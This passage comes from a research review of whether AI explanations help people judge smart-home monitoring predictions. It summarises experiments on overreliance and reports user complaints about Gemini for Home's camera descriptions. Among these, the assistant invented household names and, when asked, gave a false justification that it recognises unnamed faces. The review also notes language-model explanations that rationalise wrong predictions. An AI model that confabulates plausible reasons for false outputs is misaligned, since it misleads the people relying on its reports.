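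| Estimate the error of a new forecast after studying five earlier ones | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In every row, both groups also had the forecast, its inputs and their SHAP values, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the prose. None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically reliable, but the ranges of uncertainty are wide enough to allow a modest benefit, so these results don't show that explanations have no effect. The small drop in the first row is probably due to scoring. The software counted answers it could not read as wrong, and this happened more often with explanations. Without those answers, both figures are about 47%.

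#### Does any text raise confidence?

Lukassen and colleagues also report that explanations inflate confidence through the mere presence of text, but their detailed results support this less firmly than their summary suggests.

In the first task, confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 with the SHAP values and error statistics, and 3.92 when the explanation was added. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.62, where values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant). In the second task, the same comparison showed a significant rise, from 3.81 to 3.95 (*p* = 0.0015). The effect was little more than a tenth of a point in both tasks.

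The placebo was an explanation written for a different week, which read just as well but described the wrong forecast. It raised confidence to 3.90, an increase that narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). The real explanation scored slightly higher, but the two did not differ reliably. The researchers suggest that any fluent text might have had the same effect, though the lack of a reliable difference doesn't establish that the two texts work equally well.

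#### Unusual inputs

The clearest result is the halving in the last task, where the researchers had replaced the record of past consumption with implausible values, very low in cold weeks and very high in warm ones. On the uncorrupted weeks, the judges correctly called the forecast reliable 95.0% of the time without explanations and 98.3% with them. With explanations, they called more forecasts reliable whether or not they were, much as the daughter followed more alerts of both kinds.

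Most of the fall came from one judge, DeepSeek-R1, which recognised 55% of the corrupted forecasts without explanations and 29% with them. GPT-4o recognised only 5% without explanations and less than 1% with them, so its rate could not have fallen much further.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that designers should test explanations on unusual inputs before release, because a system that looks harmless on average can do damage on those inputs. They also suggest showing a separate warning about unusual data before the explanation. In the mother's flat, unusual inputs would include a dead battery, a drawer left open and a morning with a visitor.

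### Language models as stand-ins for people

The same two language models that wrote the explanations also made all 2,730 judgements, after being told to answer as someone with limited knowledge of machine learning. The earlier quality scores came from language models too. So the study's gap between quality and usefulness is between two sets of machine judgements, and nobody knows how large it would be for the daughter. Lukassen and colleagues think it could well be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent writing. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also cite research in which language models matched people better on broad impressions of explanations than on checking numbers, and the study's tasks depended heavily on numbers.

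A language model used as a test reader also reads a message under different conditions from someone whose mother is being monitored. It doesn't skim the message during a meeting or remember last week's false alarm, and it can't phone her to check. Whether an explanation fails or succeeds with the model, the result is a good reason to run a study with people.

In *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024), Fiori and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the explanations from the two DeXAR surveys and asked the models either to choose the best of three or to rate each from 1 to 5. They wanted an alternative to surveys because surveys are expensive, and in one earlier smart-home survey only 44% of respondents passed the attention checks. In both datasets, the models ranked the three methods in the same order as people had, with prototypes first, LIME second and Grad-CAM last,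 though in one test GPT-3.5 put prototypes only 1% ahead of LIME.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a cheap way to predict what people will like, but the evidence is limited even for that, because three methods can be ranked in only six ways. The instructions also included a criterion inspired by the researchers' earlier common-sense score, on which prototypes had already done best.

Agreement with a preference survey can show at most that a model predicts preferences. Those surveys included only correct predictions, so respondents could not reward an explanation for exposing a mistake. In Arrotta and colleagues' later tests, the reasons given by prototype-based explanations looked almost as sensible for wrong predictions as for right ones, so a company that chose its method by these preferences might pick the one that hides errors best. Fiori and colleagues acknowledge that they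 checked only whether explanations fit common sense, and they leave qualities such as understandability and trustworthiness to future work.

A language model could still save time early on, for example by throwing out sentences that mention "sensor K3". Choosing between the remaining versions requires people who could be harmed by believing a false message.

### What a convincing home trial would need

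The participants would have to be residents, relatives and paid carers who receive messages about a real household. Researchers should randomly assign whole households to one version, because someone who has read ten detailed explanations will read the next message differently even if it has no explanation. One group would get only the prediction, another a template explanation and a third an explanation written by a language model. A fourth could get a placebo of the same length, to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of extra text. The placebo should be true but uninformative, such as a sentence on how drawer sensors work, because an explanation from another day would be dangerous in a real home.

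Someone also has to establish what happened without using the sensors under test. For medicine, a carer could count the tablets at each visit, or the household could use a dispenser that records each dose. Both methods can show that a tablet was removed, but the person may not have swallowed it.

The number of wrong predictions matters more than the number of participants, because researchers can detect overreliance only when the system is wrong. Suppose relatives accept 40% of wrong predictions when the message has no explanation, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% when it has one. They need roughly 390 wrong predictions in each group. If one prediction in five is wrong, that means about 1,950 messages per group, or one a week for a year to each of 38 households. The actual requirement is higher because messages to the same household are not independent.

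Some important errors are too rare to wait for, but with the family's consent, researchers could stage them by asking the home help to open the drawer for a plaster or by switching off a sensor for a morning. A nurse or someone else outside the trial should watch on those days in case a real problem happens at the same time.

The trial should last for months, because trust grows and fades with use. The software can record which messages the daughter opens, whether she rings and how quickly. On a few randomly chosen days it could ask what she expects before showing her the message, so the researchers could calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios without questioning her at every alert. They should report acceptance of right and wrong predictions separately, and do the same for reassuring messages and alarms. The most important results are the numbers of missed doses, double doses and needless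 calls, and whether the mother still wants the sensors in her kitchen at the end.

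## Whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones

Nobody appears to have run a trial yet of whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones in home monitoring. The closest evidence comes from controlled experiments in which people saw predictions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. These experiments used other tasks, including book reviews, exam results, mazes and trivia questions.

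Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system's predictions came with explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that in every experiment they reviewed, the system alone did better than the people it was helping. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the system was right 87.0% of the time. An explanation would therefore have improved people's results just by making them accept more of the system's answers, right or wrong.

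Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not reliably make people more accurate than showing them only the AI's answer and confidence.

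Explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when that answer was wrong. On book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

### Fluent explanations of incomes and exam results

Language models can write explanations that are much more fluent than highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 320 people recruited online, though not on home monitoring. Half judged whether people in an American census earned more than a certain amount, and the other half judged whether school students would pass a course.

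Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. The predictions were right about two-thirds of the time for students and three-quarters for incomes. One group saw only this, while the other groups also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. With the persuasive explanation the increase narrowly missed significance, and with the extreme one it tapered off, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasion. This is a problem for home messages, because a plain, reasonable tone doesn't protect against overreliance.

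In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. With explanations, people followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

That may be only part of the reason accuracy stayed flat, because following a mostly correct system more often should still raise accuracy a little. Either people's reliance on the system rose more when its predictions were wrong, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain.

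The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. About 30% of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw no explanation or a neutral one, compared with 23% or 24% when they saw the persuasive ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with text from newer models and don't expect those models to change the results much, but they haven't tested the newer text on people.

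### A large gain on law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a very different result. They gave ten LSAT logic questions to 80 university students, with predictions from GPT-5 that were right for six of the ten. Again, this was not home monitoring. There were 20 students in each group:

| What students saw | Followed right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
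| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(To correct a wrong prediction, a student had to reject it and also choose the right answer.)

Students given GPT-5's explanations were the only group more accurate than the AI alone. They also did better on both right and wrong predictions, whereas in most other experiments explanations helped people with right predictions but made them worse on wrong ones. The students still left more than half of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

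The gain in accuracy is large and statistically reliable. The gain in correcting wrong predictions is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for both measures, probably by mistake.

The same researchers also tested 100 students on visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel. The students were right 24.6% of the time alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with AI help, depending on the kind of help. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the prediction made no reliable difference. Students corrected 16.2% of wrong predictions when they had a language model's explanation and 37.5% when they had probabilities, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

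In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered similar puzzles alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the prediction, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

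Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped with one task and not the other. A reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a written description of shapes back into a picture. A different, older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also explained the puzzles, and for some of them the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were. The experiments can't separate these possible causes.

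The researchers also gave the models different instructions, which may matter more than the difference in subject. They asked Claude to explain the best choice for each puzzle, but asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two on every one of the four answers to each LSAT question. So apparently the law students could use the explanations to compare the AI's answer with the alternatives, while the puzzle solvers saw an argument for only one answer.

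### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that these results are mixed because explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people check whether the answer is right. Suppose an AI classifies a maze as solvable. Without an explanation, people can check this only by solving the maze themselves. If the AI draws its route, they can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

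They contrast two explanations that both highlight text. If the question is where Einstein was born, a reader can confirm the answer from a highlighted sentence in a trusted biography. If the question is whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects is relevant but not enough to confirm the answer, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

The explanation "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02" is closer to the film review, because the daughter could confirm it without learning whether her mother took a tablet.

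Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's prediction. In all five where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also outperformed both when they saw just the prediction and its confidence.

#### Mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit, and that overreliance often results from this choice. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

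Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve without help, but had no detectable effect in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than the prediction alone, because people still had to trace them through the maze. This fits Cohen and colleagues' suggestion about describing shapes in words.

Making the error more obvious helped further. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, people never accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

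#### How far the account holds

The maze results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the task suits the theory unusually well because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw that proved it wrong, such as a route through a wall. Explanations from a home system have no equivalent flaw. A drawer opens the same way whether someone is taking out a plaster or a tablet, so an explanation that cites the opening doesn't show which one they took.

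Fok and Weld's sorting of earlier results is weaker evidence, because they already knew the results when they decided which explanations let people check a prediction. Their table lists Bansal and colleagues' expert explanations of LSAT questions among those that didn't. Three years later, Cohen and colleagues found their large gain with language-model explanations of LSAT questions, and a much smaller gain with expert explanations taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

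GPT-5's notes on all four answers may well have made checking easier, which would be consistent with the account, but nobody measured how easy checking was. A better test would be to time people finding planted errors first, and then use those times to predict which explanations will help.

Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the reader check the answer. The mother can look in the drawer whether or not the classifier used the drawer sensor. But a daughter who receives messages for years also needs to learn what the system relies on, and unfaithful reasons would mislead her about this. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people build such knowledge over time.

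### In the kitchen and in another city

The account can be turned into a rough rule for the invented household. Checking a message is worthwhile if

*q* × *v* × *B* > *C*

where *q* is how likely the reader thinks it is that the message is wrong, *v* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *B* is the harm this would prevent, and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the phone shows "taking medicine", and catching a missed dose is worth the effort of 20 phone calls. A call from the daughter would reveal 80% of mistakes, since her mother may not remember. Calling is worthwhile if the daughter thinks the chance of a mistake is above 1 / (0.8 × 20), or about 6%. Her mother can count the tablets in the drawer. If that takes a fiftieth of the effort of a call and always reveals a mistake, it is worthwhile when the mother thinks the chance is above 0.1%.

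If the reader learns from an explanation where to look or what to ask, *C* falls or *v* rises, and she has more reason to check. An explanation that only sounds convincing lowers *q*, which gives her less reason to check.

Say that the label is really wrong 30% of the time. A fluent explanation might persuade both women that it is wrong only 5% of the time. The mother should still look in the drawer, because 5% is far above her threshold. The daughter would stop ringing, because it is just below hers. The same sentence is therefore riskier for the reader who is further away. (The paid carer is somewhere in between. Counting tablets at noon is easy, but by then the morning dose is late.)

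A daughter who follows this rule will sometimes call when nothing is wrong, but that need not be a mistake. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether it was the best choice given what the person could know, rather than by whether each prediction turned out to be right. If only about 15 in 100 of the wristband's fall alerts are real, judging by outcomes would count the other 85 calls as overreliance, although calling every time is clearly sensible.

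### Showing the raw event

One possible remedy is to show the reader the evidence itself, such as the line in the log. The closest experiments gave people sources for factual answers. In one of them, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

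| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten points. People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

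Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the AI is right and on how harmful it is to accept a wrong answer compared with rejecting a right one. On these figures, adding an explanation would raise overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. The classifiers in the self-installed flats were right 64% to 71% of the time, so explanations would seem worth adding if both mistakes were equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer were twice as harmful, the threshold would rise to about 73%, and sources alone would be better. These calculations assume that people would behave as they did with trivia questions, so they show only how easily the conclusion can change.

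When the AI gave a wrong answer and no explanation, people spent longer on a question if they had sources (an average of 1.39 minutes) than if they did not (0.89 minutes). Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. This may simply be because more careful people were more likely to click.

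Some participants trusted an answer more just because it came with sources. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. In the mother's flat, even an accurate log entry might have this effect. "Kitchen medicine drawer OPENED, 08:02:41" looks like proof that she took her tablets, but it shows only that the drawer was opened.

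People look at evidence more often when it is on the same screen as the prediction. In *Show me the evidence*, another study outside home monitoring, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to fact-check eight claims each. An AI system judged each claim true or false and was right half the time. People could open two evidence documents beside each prediction, with one click for each document. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

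People accepted 73% of right predictions and 36% of wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to either rate. About 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources.

People read less when they had a real explanation. In the group without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. All three groups accepted wrong predictions about equally often, so reading less did no measurable harm. The explanations quoted the documents, and some people used them to find errors in the system's reasoning. People might depend more on the explanations if the documents were too long to read quickly.

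Every participant had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. Participants could also choose "do more research" with no extra effort, whereas a daughter using such a system would have to make a phone call, so the experiment probably made it easier to reject a prediction.

For a home system, this is another reason to put the event in the message, not behind a link, and to state what the event doesn't show. For example, "The medicine drawer opened at 8:02 for eight seconds. The sensor can't identify who opened it" gives the daughter the raw event without presenting it as proof.

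### Asking for the reader's judgement first

Another remedy is to add deliberate obstacles, which researchers call cognitive forcing. An interface can make people think before they see the AI's answer, or make them wait for the explanation or ask for it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, include interfaces without such obstacles among the things that can encourage overreliance, because they signal that nobody needs to check.

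According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept wrong predictions, but also less likely to accept right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a serious drawback in a home, where people can switch off messages they find tiresome.

Having people decide before they see an explanation doesn't seem to make explanations more useful either. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solving puzzles committed to an answer before seeing the explanation, and it raised only their confidence. In the loan experiment that tested conversational explanations, people also decided first, and explanations made them much more likely to give up a correct answer.

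Giving an answer before seeing the AI's seems to help mainly people who are confident in their own. When the puzzle solvers disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence had been 1 out of 5, and 35.9% of the time if it had been 5. Keeping the first answer helps only if it was right. If the daughter were asked "Do you think your mother has taken her tablets?" every morning, she would probably guess and find the question irritating.

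Asking her about something the sensors can't detect would make more sense. "Is anyone visiting your mother this morning?" takes a second to answer, and a "yes" would be a reason for both her and the system to treat the drawer reading with caution. Nobody has tested a question like this in a home.

### Giving evidence on both sides

An explanation could also include the best case for another answer. GPT-5's notes on all four LSAT answers are the most encouraging example, although Cohen and colleagues did not compare them with notes on the chosen answer alone. Fok and Weld make a similar prediction for mazes. When people have to judge which of three exits has the shortest route, showing them one route won't help much, but showing them the best route to each exit will.

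Bansal and colleagues tested this remedy with less encouraging results. In one version, the system highlighted the words that supported its answer in one colour and the words that supported the opposite answer in another. In a pilot study with beer reviews, people were less likely to accept wrong predictions when both sides were highlighted than when only one was. But they did worse when the AI was right, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

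Bansal and colleagues then tried showing the other side only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold (about 89% for the reviews). People agreed with these predictions less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The researchers suggest that people who doubted the AI still had to work out the right answer for themselves.

An explanation can accidentally include evidence against the answer it supports. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Since no right answer came with a contradictory explanation,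 the experiment couldn't measure how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct answer.

This is a reason not to let a language model smooth over evidence that doesn't fit, as LLMExplainer did with the television.

In the mother's flat, the message that mentions both the drawer and the front door gives evidence for and against the prediction. Mentioning the door only when the classifier is unsure would keep most messages short. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, this rule would have given both sides for seven of the AI's eight wrong predictions, because those seven were in the less confident half. It might do so for far fewer mistakes in a home. A classifier trained on the home help's usual eight o'clock arrival could be confident but wrong on a day when she opened the drawer to get a plaster, and the daughter would then read only about the drawer.

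## Evidence from everyday use: home cameras, wearables and health chatbots

Most of the evidence on products in daily use comes from complaints, questionnaires and interviews, along with some tests of the language models behind such products. In the laboratory experiments on reliance, researchers set how often the AI was wrong and recorded how people responded, but nobody controls the errors in an ordinary home, and few people record them.

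When a message misleads someone, the fault can lie in the data, in the model's reading of it, in the wording, or in what the reader does with the message. Suppose the mother agrees to a camera in her living room, and the daughter receives written descriptions of what it records:

| Where the fault lies | What might happen | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The data | The curtains are closed and the picture is almost black | A lamp, or a notice that the picture is too dark |
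| The model's reading | The software takes the home help for the mother | Better recognition, or "a person" instead of a name |
| The wording | The mother lifts a cup, and the sentence states that she took her tablets | Describing only what the camera recorded |
| The reader's use | The daughter reads "a quiet day" and assumes her mother is well | Telling her which rooms the camera doesn't cover |

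### How Gemini for Home describes a day

Since October 2025, Google's language model Gemini has written sentences about what the company's Nest cameras and doorbells record. The launch post, Google's *Gemini for Home*, contrasts old alerts such as "person detected" with a sentence about a delivery driver leaving a package on the porch. A help page, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, and a post for developers, also called *Gemini for Home*, describe the main steps:

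1. The camera detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle, and records a clip.
2. Software on the camera picks out key frames and sends them to Google's servers, which keep them with the video.
3. Gemini writes a long description and a short one. The short one goes into the phone notification, so "Person seen" may change a little later to "Person rides bike outside".
4. Each evening a summary called Home Brief recounts the day, with clips.

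Users can also search their recordings by asking questions such as "When did the dog walker come by?" The system names people using a library of faces that the household has labelled. These features require a paid subscription, and only adults with administrator rights can use them, so the daughter would need administrator rights for her mother's home.

Most of these sentences are predictions without reasons. "Dog barking and digging in garden" is the model's reading of a clip, and the evidence for it is the clip itself. Watching a clip takes a few seconds, so people should be able to catch many of the mistakes. However, the product's main attraction is that they don't have to watch. According to the help page, users "don't need to tap every recorded event to find out what happened".

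### Invented names and an empty house

Users reported errors within weeks. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) describes a user whose Home Brief recounted someone walking into the living room, sitting on a recliner and returning in the evening, although the user said nobody had been home for 24 hours. Another user's indoor cameras identified a passing car's headlights as a person moving in the room. Others complained that Google Home described cats as raccoons and a Toyota Corolla as a Tesla.

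Mistaking a cat for a raccoon does little harm, but wrongly reporting a person on the recliner would be much more serious in the mother's flat. If the mother had fallen in the bathroom, her daughter could read that she was in her usual chair and see no need to ring.

Later that month, two users reported that Google Home had used invented names, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025). Nobody has verified either account. One user read that "Michael was seen taking out the trash". The user had taken out the trash himself, no Michael lived there, and he had never entered the name. The other user, a man who lives alone, read that "Sarah" had taken out the bins and walked her dogs.

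Google responded that it was investing heavily in more accurate identification, and that all these features depended on its face recognition. Better face recognition would help the software tell apart two people in the household's library, but it seems unlikely to prevent the software from using a name that nobody had entered. One commenter suggested that the language model had supplied a name that fitted the sentence. If so, the error arose when the model wrote the text, and ordinary code could prevent it by rejecting any name that isn't in the library.

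When the first user asked the assistant about Michael, it reportedly replied that the camera "can identify faces even if you haven't explicitly named them". This reply fully qualifies as a natural-language explanation, and it gave a plausible reason for a false prediction, much as LLMExplainer did with the pill bottle.

A reviewer for 9to5Google had milder problems in November 2025. When he used a leaf blower, Gemini's description changed it to a rake halfway through. The review also repeats an observation from the technology site The Verge that Gemini had called a homeowner's shotgun a "garden tool". The reviewer noticed that Gemini tends to use vague words for objects it can't identify. That can be a reasonable way to express doubt, but "garden tool" is a specific and incorrect label for a shotgun.

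The reviewer found that the same problems carried over into Home Brief. A summary can also introduce new errors. Suppose the home help is in the mother's kitchen at eight and the mother is there at ten, and both events are accurately described as "a person is in the kitchen". A summary that combined them into "she was in the kitchen twice this morning" would be false, and the daughter could discover this only by opening both clips.

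### What Google has changed

Google's release notes, *What's new in Google Home* (2026), list a series of corrections. (They also carry a warning that Gemini helps to write them and that they may need correcting.) These are the changes that bear most directly on the descriptions:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 12 November 2025 | Users can report a missed familiar face and rate each identification |
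| 24 November 2025 | Home Brief becomes shorter, and events in which the camera detects only motion no longer get a description |
| 22 December 2025 | Better images in the face library, fewer confusions of cats with dogs, and more accurate wording in Home Brief when the software can't identify a person |
| 28 April 2026 | Descriptions become less cluttered |
| 2 June 2026 | Users can give the software their pets' names, partly to reduce misidentifications |

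The December change to Home Brief addresses the kitchen problem most directly, because it concerns what the summary should call someone whose face the camera didn't capture.

Android Authority's *Google trims the fat off Home Brief* (2025) also reported the changes of 24 November. Leaving out descriptions of motion alone probably removes many sentences about shadows and headlights, but it also makes the absence of a description harder to interpret. If the mother were lying half hidden behind the sofa, and the camera detected movement but no person, the daughter would get no description. Google says the shorter summaries keep the important details, but what counts as important depends on the household. Users can ask for a longer summary or one that focuses on particular things, such as pets.

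The product was still changing a year after its launch. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reported improvements to face and sound detection in June. In November, descriptions began to include sounds such as breaking glass and footsteps, according to *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026). Google also made the boundaries of alert zones more precise on its newest wired cameras, to reduce false alerts from passing cars and animals.

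Gemini can describe sounds such as screaming or a loud thud, but only if something in the camera's view has already triggered a recording. This limits its usefulness for someone who lives alone. If the mother fell in the bathroom while nothing moved in the living room, Gemini would not describe the thud, even if the microphone could pick it up.

Some of the remaining faults affect the video and images rather than the language. Keverenge (2026), in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands*, reported fixes in November for older Nest cameras with failing live streams and missing event thumbnails. When a thumbnail is missing, the user has to rely on the written description of the event.

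Since May 2026, users have been able to describe an event in words, such as "person takes out the trash", and have the home respond automatically. A misread clip can now switch on the lights as well as produce a false description. Google advises users to describe only clearly visible things and to write "person" or "someone" unless they have set up face recognition, and the summaries would improve if they followed the same advice.

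### Complaints and error rates

None of this evidence gives an error rate, because the reports come from people who noticed a mistake and chose to write about it, and Google's notes list improvements without figures. Some users were very positive, including one who called the first summary "spot on" and another who was impressed that the system identified the make and model of cars.

Even a very accurate product would generate complaints. If a million homes each received 20 descriptions a day and one description in a thousand were wrong, there would be 20,000 wrong descriptions every day, more than enough to fill a discussion forum with complaints. A product that was wrong a tenth of the time could generate the same complaints.

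A modest error rate also matters more in a summary than in a single alert. If a daily summary draws on 20 descriptions, each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. On nearly one day in five, the summary would be based on at least one false description.

Google could easily measure the real rate. It could take a random sample of clips from households that agreed, ask the residents who and what was in each one, and compare their answers with the descriptions and the summary. It would also need to count events that should have had a description but didn't.

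People might not want such a system even if it were accurate. One user found the summaries fairly accurate but turned off the indoor cameras after a day because reading about what he and his wife had done felt invasive. The mother might well feel the same about her daughter reading such summaries.

### Finding what is wrong in a home

Researchers can measure errors more directly by giving language models cases with known answers. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way, the newest from late 2025, on 4,400 records of smart-home devices. It used device logs instead of video.

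Some records are snapshots of 62 devices, which might show the heating and the air conditioning running at the same time. Others are sequences averaging 400 timed events, in which problems develop gradually, such as a humidifier running while the air gets drier. Half of the records contain a problem. The researchers took the normal records from real homes and from scenarios written by GPT-5, and created the problems by inserting, deleting, delaying or altering a few events.

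| Model | Problems found in snapshots | Normal snapshots flagged | Problems found in sequences | Normal sequences flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |

Zou and colleagues compare the models mainly by F1 score. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest score on sequences, 67.6%, but a program that flagged every record would score 66.7%, because it would find every problem and half of its alerts would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 56% of the time and GPT-5 about 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

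Problems are much rarer in real homes, so most alerts there would be false, as with the fall detector. If one day in a hundred were abnormal, about one in 75 of Gemini 3 Pro's alerts on sequences would be real.

The models also had to name the devices responsible. The researchers scored each answer as

location score = devices in both lists / devices in either list

where one list is the model's and the other is the correct one. Suppose the heater and the air conditioner are at fault, and the model blames the heater and the humidifier. The lists have one device in common out of three altogether, so the score is 0.33. On sequences, the best model averaged 0.365 and the ten in the main comparison averaged 0.221. Zou and colleagues conclude that models can't locate most of the problems they detect. That may be too harsh, because a model that misses a problem names no devices and so scores 0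 under this formula. The averages therefore seem to mix missed problems with misplaced blame.

For 200 of the problems, GPT-5-mini rated how closely each model's explanation matched one written by a person, from 1 to 5. The researchers counted explanations rated 4 or higher as valid. Gemini 3 Pro reached that level for 74% of the snapshots, but on sequences the best model averaged only 3.19. A daughter who received these explanations would often read the wrong cause for a real problem, and might ask the home help to check the wrong device.

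The errors here come mainly from how the models interpreted the log, because they received all of it. Accuracy stayed much the same for most models when the researchers removed repetitive events and cut the text by more than half, so length alone doesn't explain the errors either. Giving the models a few solved examples helped more, raising the average F1 score to 80.8% on snapshots and 71.2% on sequences, though that test used only 50 records of each kind.

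Current models would probably do better. The results also can't replace the missing error rate for Google's cameras, even though two of the models are versions of Gemini, because reading a device log is a different task from describing a video. No users took part in the study, so it didn't measure users' opinions or decisions.

### A wristband that always gives a number

*LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) describes a wristband that people used in their daily lives in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). The wristband, Guardian Angel, has no screen, and its parts cost about $13. It measures pulse, blood oxygen, skin temperature and movement in four-second windows. A chatbot explains the results over WhatsApp, which the users already knew, and accepts questions by text or voice.

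Cheap sensors produce noisy signals, especially when the wearer moves. Conventional software gives no reading when the signal is too poor. Guardian Angel instead passes the raw signal to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and asks it to estimate the heart rate and oxygen level. The researchers compared the two approaches on recordings from 22 healthy people, using a small neural network as the conventional method for activity.

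| | Conventional software | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows with a heart-rate and oxygen reading | 70% | 100% |
| Average heart-rate error, in beats per minute | 22.5 | 12.0 |
| Average blood-oxygen error, in percentage points | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Activity labelled correctly | 33% | 38% |

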